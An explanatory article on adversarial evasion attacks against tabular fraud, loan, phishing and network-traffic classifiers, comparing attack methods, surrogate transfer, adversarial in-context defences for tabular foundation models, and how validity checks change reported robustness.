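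A tree model can appear perfectly robust to a gradient-based attack only because the attack has no gradient to follow. FraudBench includes runs of CAPGD on the tree model XGBoost, but Zeng and colleagues warn that these runs had no effect and should serve only as a reference for unaltered data. Zeroth Order Optimization estimates the gradient by comparing the model's predictions at two very close values, but a tree model usually gives the same prediction for both. In Silva and colleagues' test, it changed none of the 1,000 predictions.

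Search methods work because they can jump across a threshold. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that make the model's output worse. MOEVA does this with a population of candidates. HopSkipJump follows the boundary between two predictions and doesn't need the score to have a gradient.

These methods can give very different results. On a card fraud dataset in FraudBench, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump looks for the nearest misclassified record instead of staying within a fixed limit, so it may have made larger changes. The test set also contained only about ten frauds. Even so, testing with Square Attack alone would have made the model look nearly unaffected.

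The choice of protocol also reversed the ranking of models. When Square Attack ignored the rules on IEEE-CIS, the neural network had a PR-AUC of 0.109 and XGBoost had 0.037. After filtering, XGBoost had 0.548 and the neural network had 0.432. Only 3.2% of the altered records for XGBoost were valid, so the second ranking mostly reflects performance on the original data.

An attacker can also compute the attack on a surrogate neural network and submit the altered records to a tree model. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Mohamed Djilani and colleagues used CAA to alter loan records to fool VIME, a neural network, and then tested a random forest on the same records. The forest's robust accuracy was 6.5%, compared with 27.5% when CAA attacked it directly. The direct attack was weaker because CAPGD cannot run on trees and the genetic search missed many valid records that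 would have fooled the forest.

A direct search sometimes lowers robust accuracy more than a surrogate does, so an evaluator should try both. On the phishing data, the direct search reduced the forest's robust accuracy to 48.3%, while records made for other models never brought it below 76%.

### Strong and weak attacks on foundation models

Djilani and colleagues also attacked two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with contexts of up to 10,000 records. The attacker could see the model and its context but change only the record to be classified. The table compares robust accuracy in per cent, again for the class an attacker would want to escape.

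| Model | Loans: no attack | Loans: CAPGD | Loans: CAA | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: CAPGD | Phishing: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| STG | 66.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | – | 10.3 | 97.4 | – | 16.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | – | 27.5 | 95.9 | – | 48.3 |

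TabICL was the most robust phishing detector tested when CAPGD was the only attack, but it fell well behind STG and the random forest when the genetic search, MOEVA, was added. Raising MOEVA from 50 to 200 iterations more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models on the phishing data. On the loan and phishing data, doubling the maximum permitted change from 0.5 to 1 had almost no effect.

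Knowing the context makes the attack much stronger. CAA reduced TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on the loan data to 9.2% when the attacker had the exact context, compared with 46.0% when the attacker built the records using only a tenth of it.

Foundation models are also convenient surrogates, because they need no training on the attacker's data. On the intensive-care data, records designed to fool TabICL lowered XGBoost's robust accuracy from 80.4% to 56.7%. None of the seven other surrogates lowered it further, though attacking XGBoost directly lowered it to 35.7%.

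### Adversarial examples in the context

Since a foundation model learns the task from its context, Djilani and colleagues put adversarial examples there instead of retraining the model. Their defence, adversarial in-context learning, works as follows:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack records in one part, using the other four as the model's context.
3. Put the altered records back into the context with their correct labels.
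4. Do the same for the other parts, then divide the context again and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Each round starts again from the clean records, so the changes don't accumulate beyond the defence's limit of 0.3. The evaluation attacks had a larger limit of 0.5. The researchers compared the defence with conventional adversarial fine-tuning, which keeps the context and changes the model's weights. The next table gives robust accuracy under CAA when both defences also used CAA to make their adversarial examples.

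| Model | Defence | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | Fine-tuned weights | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
| TabPFNv2 | Adversarial context | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | None | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| TabICL | Fine-tuned weights | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| TabICL | Adversarial context | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

Changing the context was much more effective, and it did little harm to performance on unaltered data. TabICL's false alarm rate on the phishing data rose from about 4% to 6%. Adversarially trained STG and TabNet had higher robust accuracy there, but their false alarm rates were 22% and 59%. On the loan data, however, the foundation models' robust accuracy remained far below that of an adversarially trained TabTransformer, which was about 70%. The defence also assumes that nobody else has poisoned the context.

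Measured robustness depends as much on the attack used to build the defence as on the attack used to test it. When the researchers used CAPGD, which takes less computation than CAA, to build TabPFNv2's context, the model's robust accuracy on the phishing data rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA.

This casts some doubt on the defence results in FraudBench. Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on attacked loans from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's score without any attack. Zeng and colleagues used CAPGD for both training and testing, so a genetic search might still find valid records that fool the defended network. Their other simple defence, which clips numeric values more than three standard deviations from the mean, didn't help on any of the four datasets.

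### Comparing the attack with random noise

A high success rate can also mean that the model is sensitive to any change at all. Nassiri and colleagues checked for this in an evasion experiment on network traffic, published in November 2026. They computed each attack on a surrogate model, using 50 steps with momentum. They also altered the same records with random noise, drawing each feature's change uniformly between −*ε* and *ε*, and subtracted the noise's success rate from the attack's.

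| Model | Largest gap, CIC-IDS2017 | Largest gap, N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 points, *ε* = 0.20 | 54.3 points, *ε* = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 points, *ε* = 0.05 | 51.4 points, *ε* = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 points, *ε* = 0.30 | 52.0 points, *ε* = 0.10 |

TabICL's gap on CIC-IDS2017 fell to 0.6 points at *ε* = 0.50, where the attack still had a high success rate but random noise did almost as well. Optimization added little because the model was fragile in nearly every direction, so the small gap is not evidence of robustness. On N-BaIoT, the gap rose from 0.1 points at the smallest limit to 51.4 at the largest.

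The uniform noise has the same L-infinity limit as the attack but usually a smaller L2 distance. At *ε* = 0.50, an attack that pushes all 75 features of CIC-IDS2017 to the limit has an L2 distance of 4.33, while uniform noise typically has one of about 2.5. Part of each gap may come from the size of the change rather than its direction. Noise that moved every feature by exactly *ε*, up or down at random, would be a fairer comparison.

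Neither the attack nor the noise had to produce realistic traffic. Every feature could change, and the program enforced only the range of values in the attacked sample, not types or rules between columns. Nassiri and colleagues therefore describe their results as a weakness of the models in feature space, not as proof that anyone could send such traffic. The same noise control would work for a constrained attack if the random changes also had to pass the validity check.

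### Counting the same attack under two checks

Suppose a model correctly rejects 100 loans, and an attack then alters all of them. One validity check tests each column alone. A stricter one also tests the rules between columns, such as the installment formula.

| Altered record | Misclassified | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both checks | 18 | 12 |
| Passes only the column check | 34 | 14 |
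| Fails the column check | 20 | 2 |

The attack fooled the model 72 times, but the number of successes that count depends on the check.

| Measure | Column check | Column check and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success | 72% | 72% |
| Feasible success | 52% | 18% |
| Robust accuracy, invalid attempts counted as failures | 48% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy, invalid records discarded | 26 of 78, or 33% | 12 of 30, or 40% |

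Adding the rules raises robust accuracy from 48% to 82%, even though the model and the altered records are the same. The 34 extra successes are real unless the program that feeds the model enforces the rules, in which case they are impossible and 82% is the better figure for this attack.

Suppose a second attack follows the rules at every step and finds valid, misclassified versions of 45 of the loans, including 10 of the 18 from before. Together, the two attacks succeed on 18 + 45 − 10 = 53 loans. An attacker needs only one success per loan, so robust accuracy under the strict check is at most 47%. If the model had also misclassified 25 other bad loans before any attack, it would catch only 47 of 125, or 38%, which is the figure TabularBench would report.
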